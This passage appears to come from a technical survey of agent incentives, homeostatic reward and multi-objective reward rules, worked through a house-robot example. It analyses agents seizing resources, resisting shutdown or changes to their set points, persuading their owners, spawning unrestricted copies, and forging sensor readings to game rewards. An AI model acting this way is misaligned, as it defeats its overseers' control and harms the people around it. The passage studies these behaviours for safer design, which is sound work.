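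Their toy example, the Bit Universe, makes the result easy to check. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (used up). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, or it can spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values.

Suppose the agent wants to turn a workshop's three 0s into 1s and doesn't value a garden, which also has three bits left to burn. If it leaves the garden alone, it has to burn one workshop bit to change another, and it can finish with only one 1. If it burns the garden, it gets enough energy to turn all three workshop bits into 1s. So it burns the garden, even though it has no drive to destroy gardens or gather energy.

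An agent that cares a little about the garden may still burn it. If the agent loses D points for damaging the garden, burning it gives 3 − D and sparing it gives 1, so the agent burns it whenever D is below 2. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version, in which the agent extracts resources from a region if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. They also show that an agent may change a region it values. In the Bit Universe, an agent that values the garden sets its bits to 1 or burns them, regardless of what the people who live there would prefer.

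#### Whether satisfaction removes the motive

The model can also represent a drive with a stopping point. Suppose the agent needs only one 1 in the workshop, and further 1s add nothing. It can get that from the workshop's own bits, so it has no reason to take the garden's energy. But it has no reason to spare the garden either, because burning it has no downside for the agent. Another theorem in the paper shows that if an agent can take resources from a region without giving anything up, and its goal doesn't depend on the region, at least one of its best plans takes them. A small penalty for each action would be enough to make this agent leave the garden alone.

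If attempts to change a bit can fail, the agent again has a good reason to burn the garden as a reserve, even though it still needs only one 1. Suppose each attempt uses one unit of energy and works half the time. With the workshop's three bits alone, the agent can burn two and make two attempts on the third, for a 75% chance of success. If it can also draw on the garden's three bits, it can make up to five attempts, which raises its chance to about 97%. A small penalty for each action may no longer be enough to stop it from burning the garden.

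Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a related worry about satisficing, an idea they trace to the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficing agent carries out any plan that passes some threshold instead of looking for the best one. They point out that building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal would be a sure way to pass the threshold. The first agent would then be satisfied, even though the second might pursue the goal without limit.

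#### How far the argument reaches

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trades only while trade brings it more than force would. Some writers expect powerful agents to trade and cooperate because both are useful for almost any goal. It may be safe to assume that trade brings more than force for an agent weaker than humanity as a whole, but not for one much stronger. Some also expect such agents to leave people alone because there is so much energy elsewhere, but the agent can take both that energy and the Earth's. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so the agent would leave it alone only if taking it used more resources than it gained.

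The model's agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the results may have little bearing on what a particular limited algorithm will find. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model handles self-preservation only crudely. The model shows what an extremely capable maximiser would do, but does not establish how capable a system has to be before it starts to behave that way.

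We can also argue for this tendency by counting goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) builds on earlier work in which Turner and colleagues replaced the usual score in the video game Pac-Man with many other possible reward functions. For most of these, the best policy keeps Pac-Man alive, because death rules out nearly everything else that could happen. Suppose dying leads to one final state and surviving leaves three others within reach. If we assign rewards to the four states at random, the best one requires survival in three cases out of four. If surviving leaves 99 states within reach, the best one requires survival in 99 cases out of 100.

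The 2022 paper extends this result from perfect planners to a range of other decision-making methods. But designers don't pick goals at random, and a satiable goal that the agent can meet early might not require it to keep many options open. The paper presents the step from its theorems to real, power-seeking AI systems as speculation.

A drive that causes no trouble when tried in a weak robot may need screening again in a more capable one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that once an agent is capable enough, pursuing any fixed objective that scores outcomes tends to end in catastrophe, because people can't write down everything they care about.

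Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two solutions: designers can avoid building powerful agents that maximise anything, or they can choose goals that give the agent the right incentives in the places where people live. The house robot's designers can begin to do both by asking the three questions about anything the robot might acquire while pursuing its goals. A spare battery helps it stay charged, and so does a second spare or the neighbour's battery. If the drive for charge gives the robot no reason to stop at one spare, the designers need to limit what it may take as well as how much charge it seeks.

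## Giving each drive a point of satisfaction

The house robot's drive to charge needs a rule for when the robot has charged enough. Homeostatic reward provides one, but a cap on the reading at each step does not. Under homeostatic reward, the robot earns reward only when a reading moves closer to its set point and loses reward when the reading moves away, so a robot that already has enough charge earns nothing by staying on its charger.

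### From drive reduction to a formula

The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. In this theory, the body has a need when it departs from its best state, for example when it is short of water. The need produces a drive, and whatever reduces the drive rewards the animal.

Critics pointed to facts that the theory couldn't explain. Animals eat and drink before they run short. A light that signals food motivates them, although it doesn't reduce hunger. Food injected into a vein meets the need, but animals don't find it rewarding. The theory also couldn't explain why Olds's rats stimulated their own brains.

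Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, answer most of these objections by combining Hull's idea with reinforcement learning. A learning agent comes to value a light that predicts food, and it can learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment, rats received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. They also suggest that the brain estimates a food's benefit from its taste and smell, so injected food, which bypasses the mouth, brings no reward.

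Their formula starts from a list of internal variables, h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set point, h₁*, h₂* and so on. The drive D is the distance of the whole list from the set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises as the agent gets further away. The reward for a step is the fall in the drive:

r = D(now) − D(next)

Suppose the robot's designers set n = 2 and m = 1, so that the drive is the sum of the squared shortfalls. They choose set points of 80% for charge and 90% for tidiness, and count ten percentage points as one unit. If the battery is at 40% charge and 80% of the rooms are tidy, the robot is 4 units short of charge and 1 unit short of tidiness, so its drive is 4² + 1² = 17.

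| Action | Charge shortfall | Tidiness shortfall | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 | 1 | 17 | |
| Charge | 3 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Charge | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Charge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tidy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Charge | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

At the start, a unit of charge adds 7 to the robot's reward and a unit of tidiness adds 1, so the robot goes to its charger. Each further unit of charge adds less, and a unit beyond the set point subtracts 1. With a weighted sum, every unit of charge would add the same amount however full the battery was.

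Squaring the shortfall also makes the robot cautious. When it is 4 units short of charge, a guaranteed gain of 2 units earns a reward of 16 − 4 = 12. An even chance of gaining 4 units or nothing earns 8 on average, although the expected gain in charge is the same.

Keramati and Gutkin prefer values with n > m > 1, because one strong need then reduces the reward for meeting the others, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals. With n = 3 and m = 2, tidying the last unit earns a reward of 1 if the battery is at its set point, but only about 0.06 if the battery is 4 units short. With the simple sum of squares, tidying that unit earns 1 in both cases.

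### Why the total cannot exceed the starting drive

The rewards in the table, up to the point where both needs are met, add up to 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 17, which is the drive the robot started with. This is no coincidence. If D₀ is the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the total reward over k steps is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₖ₋₁ − Dₖ) = D₀ − Dₖ.

In this telescoping sum, every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Since a drive can't fall below zero, the total can't exceed D₀, however long the robot runs and whatever it does to its readings. A robot that forges both readings at their set points earns 17 and then has nothing more to gain. An agent that can give itself a reward of 1 at every step has no such limit, because its total grows with the number of steps.

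But a total that depends only on the start and the end puts no value on what happens in between. The robot could let its battery run almost flat, recharge it at the last minute and earn as much as a robot that had kept its battery near the set point all day. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting removes this indifference. For any path that ends at the set points,

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

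The starting drive is fixed, so when γ is below 1, the policy that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of drives lowest. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable are then equivalent. Total reward still has a ceiling, because the subtracted part can't be negative.

With γ = 0.9, a robot that charges first and then tidies, as in the table, earns a discounted reward of about 15.3. If it tidies first, it earns about 14.2, because it spends longer with a large drive. Without discounting, it earns 17 in either order. Keramati and Gutkin compare the problem to an hour's walk between two points on a hillside by someone who wants to keep the sum of the heights as low as possible. If early heights count for more, the walker should go straight down, stay at the bottom and climb only at the end.

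Agents could also learn to stay near the set point without first experiencing extreme states. One agent started 30 units from the set point and never went more than 40 units from it in a million steps of trial and error. But it could move only one unit at a time, so it received increasing penalties long before it could reach a dangerous level, whereas a robot at the top of a staircase could fall without any such warning.

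### Three ways to lose the bound

The bound fails if the designers reward the robot for reducing a need without penalizing it when the need grows. This can happen, for example, if they calculate the reward only when the robot acts, or replace every negative reward with zero. Suppose the battery loses four units during the day. If the robot recharges after each unit, it earns 1 each time, or 4 in all. If it waits until the battery is four units short, it earns 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 16. Waiting until the battery is eight units short earns 64, compared with 8 for recharging after each unit. The robot therefore earns the most by running its battery as low as it safely can, and it can earn more by emptying a wardrobe onto the floor and tidying up again.

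Penalizing the robot as its need grows removes the gain from letting its charge run down before recharging. Losing four units brings a total penalty of 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which equals the reward for recharging. With discounting, waiting leaves the robot slightly worse off, because the penalty comes before the reward.

A bonus for the act itself also removes the limit on total reward. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed amount to the reward for each portion, whatever the animal's state. Their simulated agents started 50 units below the set point. They settled at the set point when given plain food and above it when given tasty food of the same nutritional value. If the robot's designers add a bonus of 4 for each unit of charge, the robot keeps charging to 100% instead of stopping at 80%. Each time the battery then loses a unit and regains it, the changes in the drive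 cancel out but the robot keeps the bonus, so its total reward can grow forever. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that stimulating the brain's reward circuits makes animals eat long after they have met their energy needs.

The last failure comes from calculating reward from a prediction. In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals could peck a key for water. When the water came by mouth, they pecked until they had drunk enough. When the same amount went through a tube into the stomach, they never learned to peck. But when the water was split between the two routes, they stopped at the same total regardless of the split. So water in the mouth made pecking rewarding, but the total water in the body ended the thirst.

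An agent built this way can keep earning reward for something that never meets its need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin because its taste leads them to overestimate its nutritional value. Suppose the robot earns its reward when it docks, based on how much charge it expects. If the charger is broken, a robot that is 4 units short earns a reward of 7, stays 4 units short and can earn 7 again. A robot that corrected its expectations after each attempt would soon stop, but only if it read its battery accurately.

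### Homeostatic agents since 2014

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews what researchers have since done with the theory. It uses the same drive function with m and n exchanged. Early agents chose among a few actions in very simple worlds. More recent ones use deep neural networks, take camera images as input and control simulated bodies with continuous movements. In some simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies without any reward for moving, because they had to reach food. One group has trained a physical robot with homeostatic reward.

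Agents with several linked needs can behave in ways that look wrong at first. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system recover. An agent that minimises its drive over the long term may similarly let that drive increase for a while. This makes the agent harder to supervise, because an observer who sees a robot neglecting its battery can't immediately tell whether it is malfunctioning or following a plan.

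Much of the work still aims to explain animals. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine signals that depend on an animal's need for salt and on the salt's taste, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies it to eating over long periods. Other researchers have used the theory to model disorders. In a model of cocaine addiction, for example, the set point shifts. The same thing could happen to an artificial drive if its designers let the set point adapt to experience. If the set point kept rising, the drive would have no stopping point.

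Keramati and Gutkin acknowledged that their theory covered only rewards that a bodily system regulates, which left out novelty and social contact. Yoshida and colleagues report some progress. One proposal treats a person's financial goals as set points, and a 2025 study found a circuit in the hypothalamus that seems to regulate social contact much as hunger is regulated. Designers face a harder problem in choosing the set point, because a battery has a sensible level of charge but nobody knows how much novelty is enough for a robot.

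### The case for safety

Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) that agents with set points would be safer than agents that maximise. He stresses that too much of something should count as a failure of the drive itself. This is stricter than diminishing returns, under which more is still slightly better. For example, an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips has a reason not to make the 101st.

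His simplest formula penalizes the agent at each step by a weighted sum of its squared distances from the set points, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's rewards it for getting closer. If no policy can end the run early, the two formulas rank policies in the same order, because Keramati and Gutkin's total discounted reward equals the starting drive minus a multiple of the discounted sum of later drives. Yoshida and colleagues note a related link to reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress that can speed up learning without changing the agent's goal.

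#### Bounded stakes

Pihlakas argues that bounded drives lower the stakes of each objective and so weaken the incentive for extreme behaviour. Suppose the robot has met both needs, but an accident could destroy its charger and leave the battery permanently 4 units short. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the accident would give the robot a reward of −16. The robot can therefore gain at most 16 by guarding the charger, however far ahead it plans. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step while its charger works could lose 100 if γ = 0.99 and 1,000 if γ = 0.999.

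If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 at each step and γ = 0.99, the expected loss is about 8.0. It falls to about 1.5 at 1 in 1,000 and about 0.16 at 1 in 10,000. The robot still gains something from each extra precaution, so a set point alone doesn't end the drive for security that Cohen and Hutter describe. But the designers know the largest possible gain in advance, so they can set a penalty for effort that outweighs the last small improvements. They also need to limit the worst case, since a shortfall of 8 units would raise the possible loss from 16 to 64.

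#### Stopping when the work is done

Pihlakas expects an agent with all its needs met to stay idle rather than look for further improvements. This would limit the harm it could do, though he doesn't claim that it would prevent harm entirely. The idleness is also temporary. He points out that a need for novelty may be satisfied one day and return the next, so a drive bounded at any one time can still consume resources without end. The robot's battery also drains every day, so its total electricity use keeps growing for as long as it runs.

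A set point is more dangerous when the agent can't reach it. If a family with small children sets a robot's tidiness target at 100%, the robot may never stop tidying, which can take time from everything else it does. Pihlakas accepts that agents will sometimes have to abandon such objectives, and that some objectives that serve as means to others, such as accumulating money, may remain unbounded.

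#### Interruption and changed set points

A maximiser may resist being switched off because it could earn more reward by staying on. Pihlakas argues that an agent at its set points has no strong reason to resist. The telescoping sum supports this argument, provided that no rewards or penalties follow the shutdown. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the robot's total future reward can't be positive when its drive is zero, so it loses nothing by stopping. A robot with a drive of 17 can still gain up to 17, so it may resist until it has met its needs.

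Pihlakas's own formula has a different weakness. It penalizes the agent for every step away from the set points, and shutting down ends the penalties, so the robot might switch itself off instead of tidying. A bounded reward doesn't guarantee useful work. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* ended their episodes with the task unsolved.

Changing a set point is harder to get right. Pihlakas wants the agent neither to resist such changes nor to cause them. Suppose the robot has reached a tidiness set point of 50% and its owners raise it to 90%. The drive jumps from 0 to 16. If the designers penalize the robot for the jump, it loses 16 immediately and regains only about 13.2 in discounted reward by tidying (with γ = 0.9), so it would do better to prevent the change. If they don't penalize it, the robot gains about 13.2 and has a reason to persuade its owners to raise their standards. A penalty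 equal to that gain would leave it indifferent, but to set the penalty the designers would have to predict how well the robot will do under the new standard. Pihlakas says the details still need to be worked out and tested.

### The agent that keeps recounting

An agent with a bounded goal may keep working after it has met that goal. In Nick Bostrom's example, an agent's goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps recounting to become slightly more confident, and it might take over ever more resources to check its work.

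A set point prevents one form of overproduction, in which an agent makes spares in case it is short. Suppose an agent that wants 100 paperclips thinks there is a 1% chance that it has only 99. If its goal is to have at least 100, making a spare raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so it has a reason to make one. If its goal is to have exactly 100 and its drive is the squared error, a spare has a 1% chance of reducing the drive by 1 and a 99% chance of increasing it by 1. The spare would increase the drive by 0.98 on average, so the agent won't make it.

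The agent may still recount. If each recount lets it find and correct nine errors in ten, the first reduces the expected drive by 0.009, from 0.01 to 0.001, and the second reduces it by only 0.0009. The agent would never stop recounting if effort carried no penalty, but with a penalty of 0.005 per count, it recounts once and then rests.

Pihlakas considers a similar case, an AI that spends the universe's resources on verifying that it is safe. He answers that checking should itself have diminishing returns, and that other needs will become more pressing as the agent neglects them. The second answer works only while the agent has other needs that recounting would leave unmet. If every other drive is at its set point, the agent loses nothing by recounting, unless the designers have also given it a reason to save time or energy.

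The objection applies to agents that care about the actual number of paperclips. An agent that cares only about the number on its counter has no reason to recount once the counter shows 100. But it may want to protect the counter from anyone who could change it.

### Whether a satisficer becomes a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer, an agent that settles for "good enough", may not remain one. His satisficer's threshold is a level of expected utility. If the threshold is nine expected paperclips, the agent meets it once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But an agent that maximises expected paperclips will do at least as well by that measure as one that satisfices. The easiest way for a satisficer that can rewrite its own code to reach its threshold may therefore be to turn itself into a maximiser.

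A reader gave an example set on a game show. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to receive 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she has to rewrite herself to meet her threshold.

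The example depends on Sally valuing the tenth paperclip while being willing to settle for nine. Another reader pointed out that the problem disappears if the utility function includes the limit, so that a tenth paperclip adds nothing. If utility falls beyond the target, as it does with a set point, the agent would strictly prefer not to become a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already maximising a bounded function. Both points are correct. A homeostatic agent has no reason to build something that makes endless paperclips, but it may have a reason to build something that constantly protects its set point.

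One reader of Pihlakas's post illustrated this objection with a "lazy" AI, which wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work. But it could rent a server, copy its own code there and delete the part that makes the copy lazy. The copy would build the fortress while the original rested. Giving the AI other needs wouldn't help, since it could meet those needs while the copy worked.

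Pihlakas agreed that this could happen. He regards homeostasis as a requirement for safety, not a complete solution, and made several replies:

- The copy is not free, because the original agent should answer for whatever the copy does.
- A properly built copy would have several objectives of its own and would stop when more walls were no longer worth the cost.
- The copy should also respect the original's other set points, which the building work might harm.
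- People usually want 100 paperclips in order to use them, so the number in the bin doesn't have to stay at 100.

The last reply is useful advice for writing the task, because a drive that ends with delivery leaves the agent nothing to guard afterward. The second and third describe how a copy ought to behave, but the objection is that the original gains by building one that behaves differently. The first works only if the original's own reward reflects the copy's actions. In the recounting example, the agent stops counting at an expected drive of 0.001 because another count would carry a penalty of 0.005. If the penalty for starting a tireless copy is 0.0005, the agent will start one. The designers could prevent this by penalizing the agent for all the time and energy used by any program it starts, but they would have to be able to trace those programs.

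Another reader thought Pihlakas's design well suited to agents of roughly human intelligence and speed that can't make large numbers of copies of themselves. How well it works also depends on the size of the unmet need. A penalty of 0.01 for starting a program deters an agent that could gain only 0.001 from a copy, but not a house robot that has an unmet drive of 17, can't reach its charger and could build a helper to fetch it.

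## Combining drives so that none can stand in for another

Set points define how much charge and tidiness are enough, but the house robot also needs a rule for choosing when it can't have both. A robot that always charges scores (10, 0) for charge and tidiness, one that always tidies scores (0, 10), and one that divides its time scores (4, 4). No weighted sum of the two scores ranks the third robot highest. Several other rules do, but each has a drawback.

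### Putting the worst-off drive first

The simplest alternative, maximin, ranks outcomes by their lowest score:

u = min(x₁, x₂, …)

This is the lower-score rule that selected the balanced policy earlier. Its drawback is that the robot gets no credit for improving any drive except the worst, so (4, 4) and (4, 9) score the same.

With many drives, nearly every action harms at least one of them. If doing nothing scores 0 and every action pushes some drive below 0, the agent does nothing. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) calls this decision paralysis and suggests that the agent ask a person for help when its rule vetoes an action that a weighted sum would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan.

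Designers can also put the drives in order and give the first one a threshold. The robot might first maximise min(tidiness, 4), and then choose the policy with the most charge among those that tie. A policy of always charging falls short of the threshold. The other two policies reach it, so the robot divides its time because that brings more charge. No amount of charge can compensate for tidiness below 4, and tidiness above 4 adds nothing. But the designers have to know the right threshold in advance, and a robot with a tidiness of 3.9 would give up all its charge to gain the last 0.1.

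### An exponential penalty for neglect

The computer scientist Matthias Rolf proposed a smoother rule in 2020:

u = −(e^(−x₁) + e^(−x₂) + …)

Always charging scores −(e^(−10) + e⁰), or about −1.00, and so does always tidying. Dividing the time scores −2e^(−4), or about −0.04, the highest of the three.

This rule works like a weighted sum whose weights change with the readings. When charge is at 10 and tidiness is at 0, another point of tidiness adds 0.63 and another point of charge adds only 0.00003. When both are at 4, another point of either adds about 0.012.

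The combined result is still one number, which critics of single rewards could object to. But the robot can learn a separate estimate for each drive and combine them only when it chooses an action, which keeps the information that a single reward would lose. The robot may have to learn them separately, because the theorem by Skalse and Abate means that no reward without memory can reproduce Rolf's rule for returns.

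A more serious objection is that the result depends on the scale of the readings. If the designers record scores out of 1 instead of 10, always charging gets −1.37 and dividing the time gets −1.34, so dividing the time is only slightly better. If they record scores out of 0.1, the values are −1.905 and −1.922, and the robot goes back to charging all day. The exponential curve is almost a straight line near zero, so with small readings the rule behaves like an equal-weight sum. With very large readings, it behaves like maximin.

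Designers may also want some drives to take priority over others. *Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) subtracts a constant c from a drive's expected return before applying the exponential. With c = 5, the drive's term becomes about 148 (e⁵) times as large. This factor is also a weight, but its influence fades as the robot meets the need.

The method was tested on an agent with drives for energy, physical health and curiosity, using constants of 5, 5 and 0. The agent explored two grid worlds for 100,000 steps in each of ten runs. In the larger world, an agent that combined its drives with a weighted sum had a significantly negative energy total on 96.75% of steps and a significantly negative health total on 57.52%. With the exponential rule, the figures were 9.89% and 2.17%, and the agent explored about as well.

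Al-Husaini and Rolf tried only a few priority constants and chose the scale of the curiosity reward by hand. A weighted sum that gave curiosity less weight might have done better. But they had already found that weighted sums depended strongly on the exact reward values, while the exponential rule with thresholds performed adequately in every case they tested (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2021).

### Rules that still respond to large gains

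Under Rolf's rule, the robot has almost nothing left to gain once its readings pass 4 or 5. Smith and colleagues wanted an agent that avoids losses but still responds to large gains. Their main proposal, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), applies this function to each reading and adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Gains count logarithmically and losses exponentially. If two drives are at zero, an action that adds 3 to one and takes 1 from the other scores 1.39 − 1.72 = −0.33, so the agent refuses it. If the gain is 5 instead, the score is 1.79 − 1.72 = 0.07, and the agent accepts. Under maximin, the agent would refuse the action however large the gain.

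The same paper proposes three other functions:

- ELA, 1 − e^(−x), is Rolf's rule plus a constant, so it leads to the same choices.
- LELA, x + 1 − e^(−x), makes large gains count almost in full. It gives always charging 11.0 and dividing the time 9.96, so it fails the three-policy example.
- SEBA adds the main drive's reading unchanged and subtracts the square of any departure from a target on the other drives. It lets one drive have a set point while another has no limit.

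### Forging one reading and forging both

Suppose again that the robot can spend a whole episode forging its charge score, which gives a record of (100, 0). A robot with access to both stored readings could record (100, 100). The table shows what each policy earns when the designers apply the rule to every episode separately. The last row uses the negative sum of squared distances from set points of 4.

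| Rule | Always charge (10, 0) | Divide the time (4, 4) | Forge charge (100, 0) | Forge both (100, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 5 | 4 | 50 | 100 |
| Maximin | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Rolf's exponential rule | −1.00 | −0.04 | −1.00 | almost 0 |
| SFELLA | 2.40 | 3.22 | 4.62 | 9.23 |
| Squared distance | −52 | 0 | −9,232 | −18,432 |

An agent no longer gains by forging one reading under maximin or the exponential rule. It still gains under SFELLA, because a logarithm grows without limit, so a forged charge score above 24 beats the balanced policy.

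The designers can fix this by moving the zero point. If they subtract 4 from every score, a tidiness of 0 becomes −4 and contributes −53.6. The robot would then have to forge a charge score of about 2 × 10²³ to make up for it. SFELLA's protection therefore depends on where the designers put zero, which is much like choosing a set point. The exponential rule is less sensitive, since moving every zero point by the same amount doesn't change its ranking. Moving only one, however, changes the drives' relative priorities.

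The robot scores higher by forging both readings than by honest work under every rule in the table except squared distance. Under squared distance, it can forge two readings of exactly 4, but it gains nothing because honest work also scores 0. This holds only if honest work can reach the set points. With set points of 10, dividing the time scores −72 and forging (10, 10) scores 0.

Putting the photograph over the camera takes little time, gives a record of about (10, 10), and earns −0.0001 under the exponential rule, so one forged reading can still be enough. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent may be less likely to wirehead if it has to satisfy many built-in objectives. They did not test this, and it would work only if the agent could neither forge the readings together nor forge one with little effort and satisfy the rest.

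Under the exponential rule, a robot in good condition has little to gain from forging its readings. A robot that scores (4, 4) can gain at most 0.04 by forging both, so a small penalty that it can't forge would deter it. But the steep penalty that protects a neglected drive also makes that drive's reading the most rewarding one to forge. If the robot's tidiness reading fell to −5, forging it back to 0 would gain the robot about 147.

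### Each episode or the average

The table would look different if the designers applied the rules to average scores. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, set out the two options, where R is the list of returns from one episode and E is the average over episodes:

- rule applied to the average: u(E[R])
- rule applied to each episode: E[u(R)]

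Tossing a coin to choose between charging and tidying gives an average of (5, 5). The exponential rule gives −0.01 when applied to that average, which is better than the −0.04 for dividing the time between the two. When the rule is applied to each episode instead, the coin toss gets −1.00, which is worse than −0.04.

Whether designers apply the rule to average scores or to each episode also affects tampering. Suppose the robot forges its charge score in one episode out of ten and tidies in the other nine. Its average scores are (10, 9), which earn −0.0002 under the exponential rule, better than any honest policy in the example. If designers apply the rule to each episode instead, each one earns about −1.00. So designers must apply even the exponential rule to each episode to stop the robot from gaining by a single forged reading. Al-Husaini and Rolf apply theirs to expected returns, which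 in principle leaves it open to occasional forgery.

To judge each episode, an agent must remember the rewards so far. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and at the second step the agent can choose either. Under maximin, an agent that remembers the first reward picks the other one and always scores 4, while one that doesn't remember picks wrongly half the time and averages 2.

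Because of this memory, the agent still needs its reward after training ends, unlike a conventional agent with a fixed policy. This can be impractical. Vamplew and Foale point to robots that learned to fold clothes and open doors. Calculating their rewards required extra equipment, such as thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors, which may not be available where the robots work.

The designers could train a model to predict the rewards instead. But the model would predict the average, (2, 2), for the first step in the example, so the agent would still pick wrongly half the time. If another route always gave (3, 3), the agent would do better to take it and earn 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise training the agent on predicted rewards from the start if the real ones won't be available later.

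The house robot's designers therefore can't simply remove the tidiness camera after training. If a photograph fell over the lens, the robot would register the rooms as tidy and spend the day charging, even though it was no longer learning.

### Benchmark results

Smith and colleagues compared their functions with a weighted sum and with a threshold method that earlier researchers had tuned for the same four grid worlds:

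- In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers two bottles. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile it crosses.
- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- In Doors, it can take a short route through doors, which it should close behind it, or a longer way round.
- In Sokoban, it has to move a box out of its way. The quickest push sends the box into a corner for good.

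The agent received one reward for finishing quickly and another for avoiding side effects. A hidden score added penalties for lasting damage, such as 50 points for each bottle left on the floor. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for 100 more without learning. The researchers repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average hidden score during learning, then the score afterwards.

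| Task | Weighted sum | Threshold method | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.48 / 27.42 | 1.81 / 36.00 | 6.54 / 36.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.76 / 43.70 | 27.09 / 43.63 | 27.99 / 43.64 |
| Doors | −0.47 / 25.00 | 3.87 / 43.00 | 4.38 / 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 / −4.00 | 10.76 / 40.00 | −10.29 / 4.36 |

SFELLA learned faster than the threshold method on three tasks and ended up performing about as well. The difference was largest in Breakable Bottles, where the threshold agent sometimes picked up two bottles and then stalled because any step towards the goal risked a breakage. SFELLA always gave some weight to delivery. The researchers also tested SFELLA on readings rounded to coarse steps. With steps of 100, its score in Breakable Bottles fell from about 6.5 to 1.39 or −40.38, depending on which reading they rounded.

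In Sokoban, SFELLA failed even after learning. Its final score of 4.36 would be the average of 100 runs if 19 scored 40 and 81 scored −4, so it probably pushed the box into the corner in most runs. In an early version of the study, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), SFELLA scored slightly higher than the threshold method in Sokoban during learning, at 11.06 to 10.91, but the later paper doesn't support this result.

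The scale of the side-effect penalty also mattered in these tests. Smith and colleagues had expected SFELLA to handle changes of scale better than the threshold method, but the results were mixed. When they multiplied the penalty by 10, SFELLA's final score in Sokoban rose from 4.36 to 40. When they divided it by 10, SFELLA still scored 43 in Doors, but the threshold method fell to 25. When they divided it by 100, both methods failed on both tasks.

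They also compared SFELLA with Rolf's rule in a world where the agent has to keep up its supplies of food and water. Agents using either rule balanced the two, while an agent with a weighted sum settled on one. The researchers then added gold, which the agent never used up. With gold at its highest value, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40 for the agent using Rolf's rule. This slightly reduced the SFELLA agent's food and water.

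Smith and colleagues consider this response to gold an advantage of SFELLA. It is a drawback for a designer worried about wireheading, because an agent that neglects food a little for real gold will also neglect it a little for a forged gold reading.

### Turning towards whatever is lacking

Kompella, Kazerounian and Schmidhuber, in *An Anti-Hebbian Learning Rule to Represent Drive Motivations for Reinforcement Learning* (2014), avoid set points altogether. Their agent keeps a list of drive strengths, D, which always has length 1 when drawn as an arrow. If s lists what the agent has just received, and the drives have equal priority, its reward is

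r = D · s,

which means multiplying each amount received by the strength of its drive and adding the results. The agent then replaces D with

(1 − η)D − η(D · s)s,

where η is a learning rate, and rescales it to length 1. This turns the arrow away from whatever the agent has been receiving.

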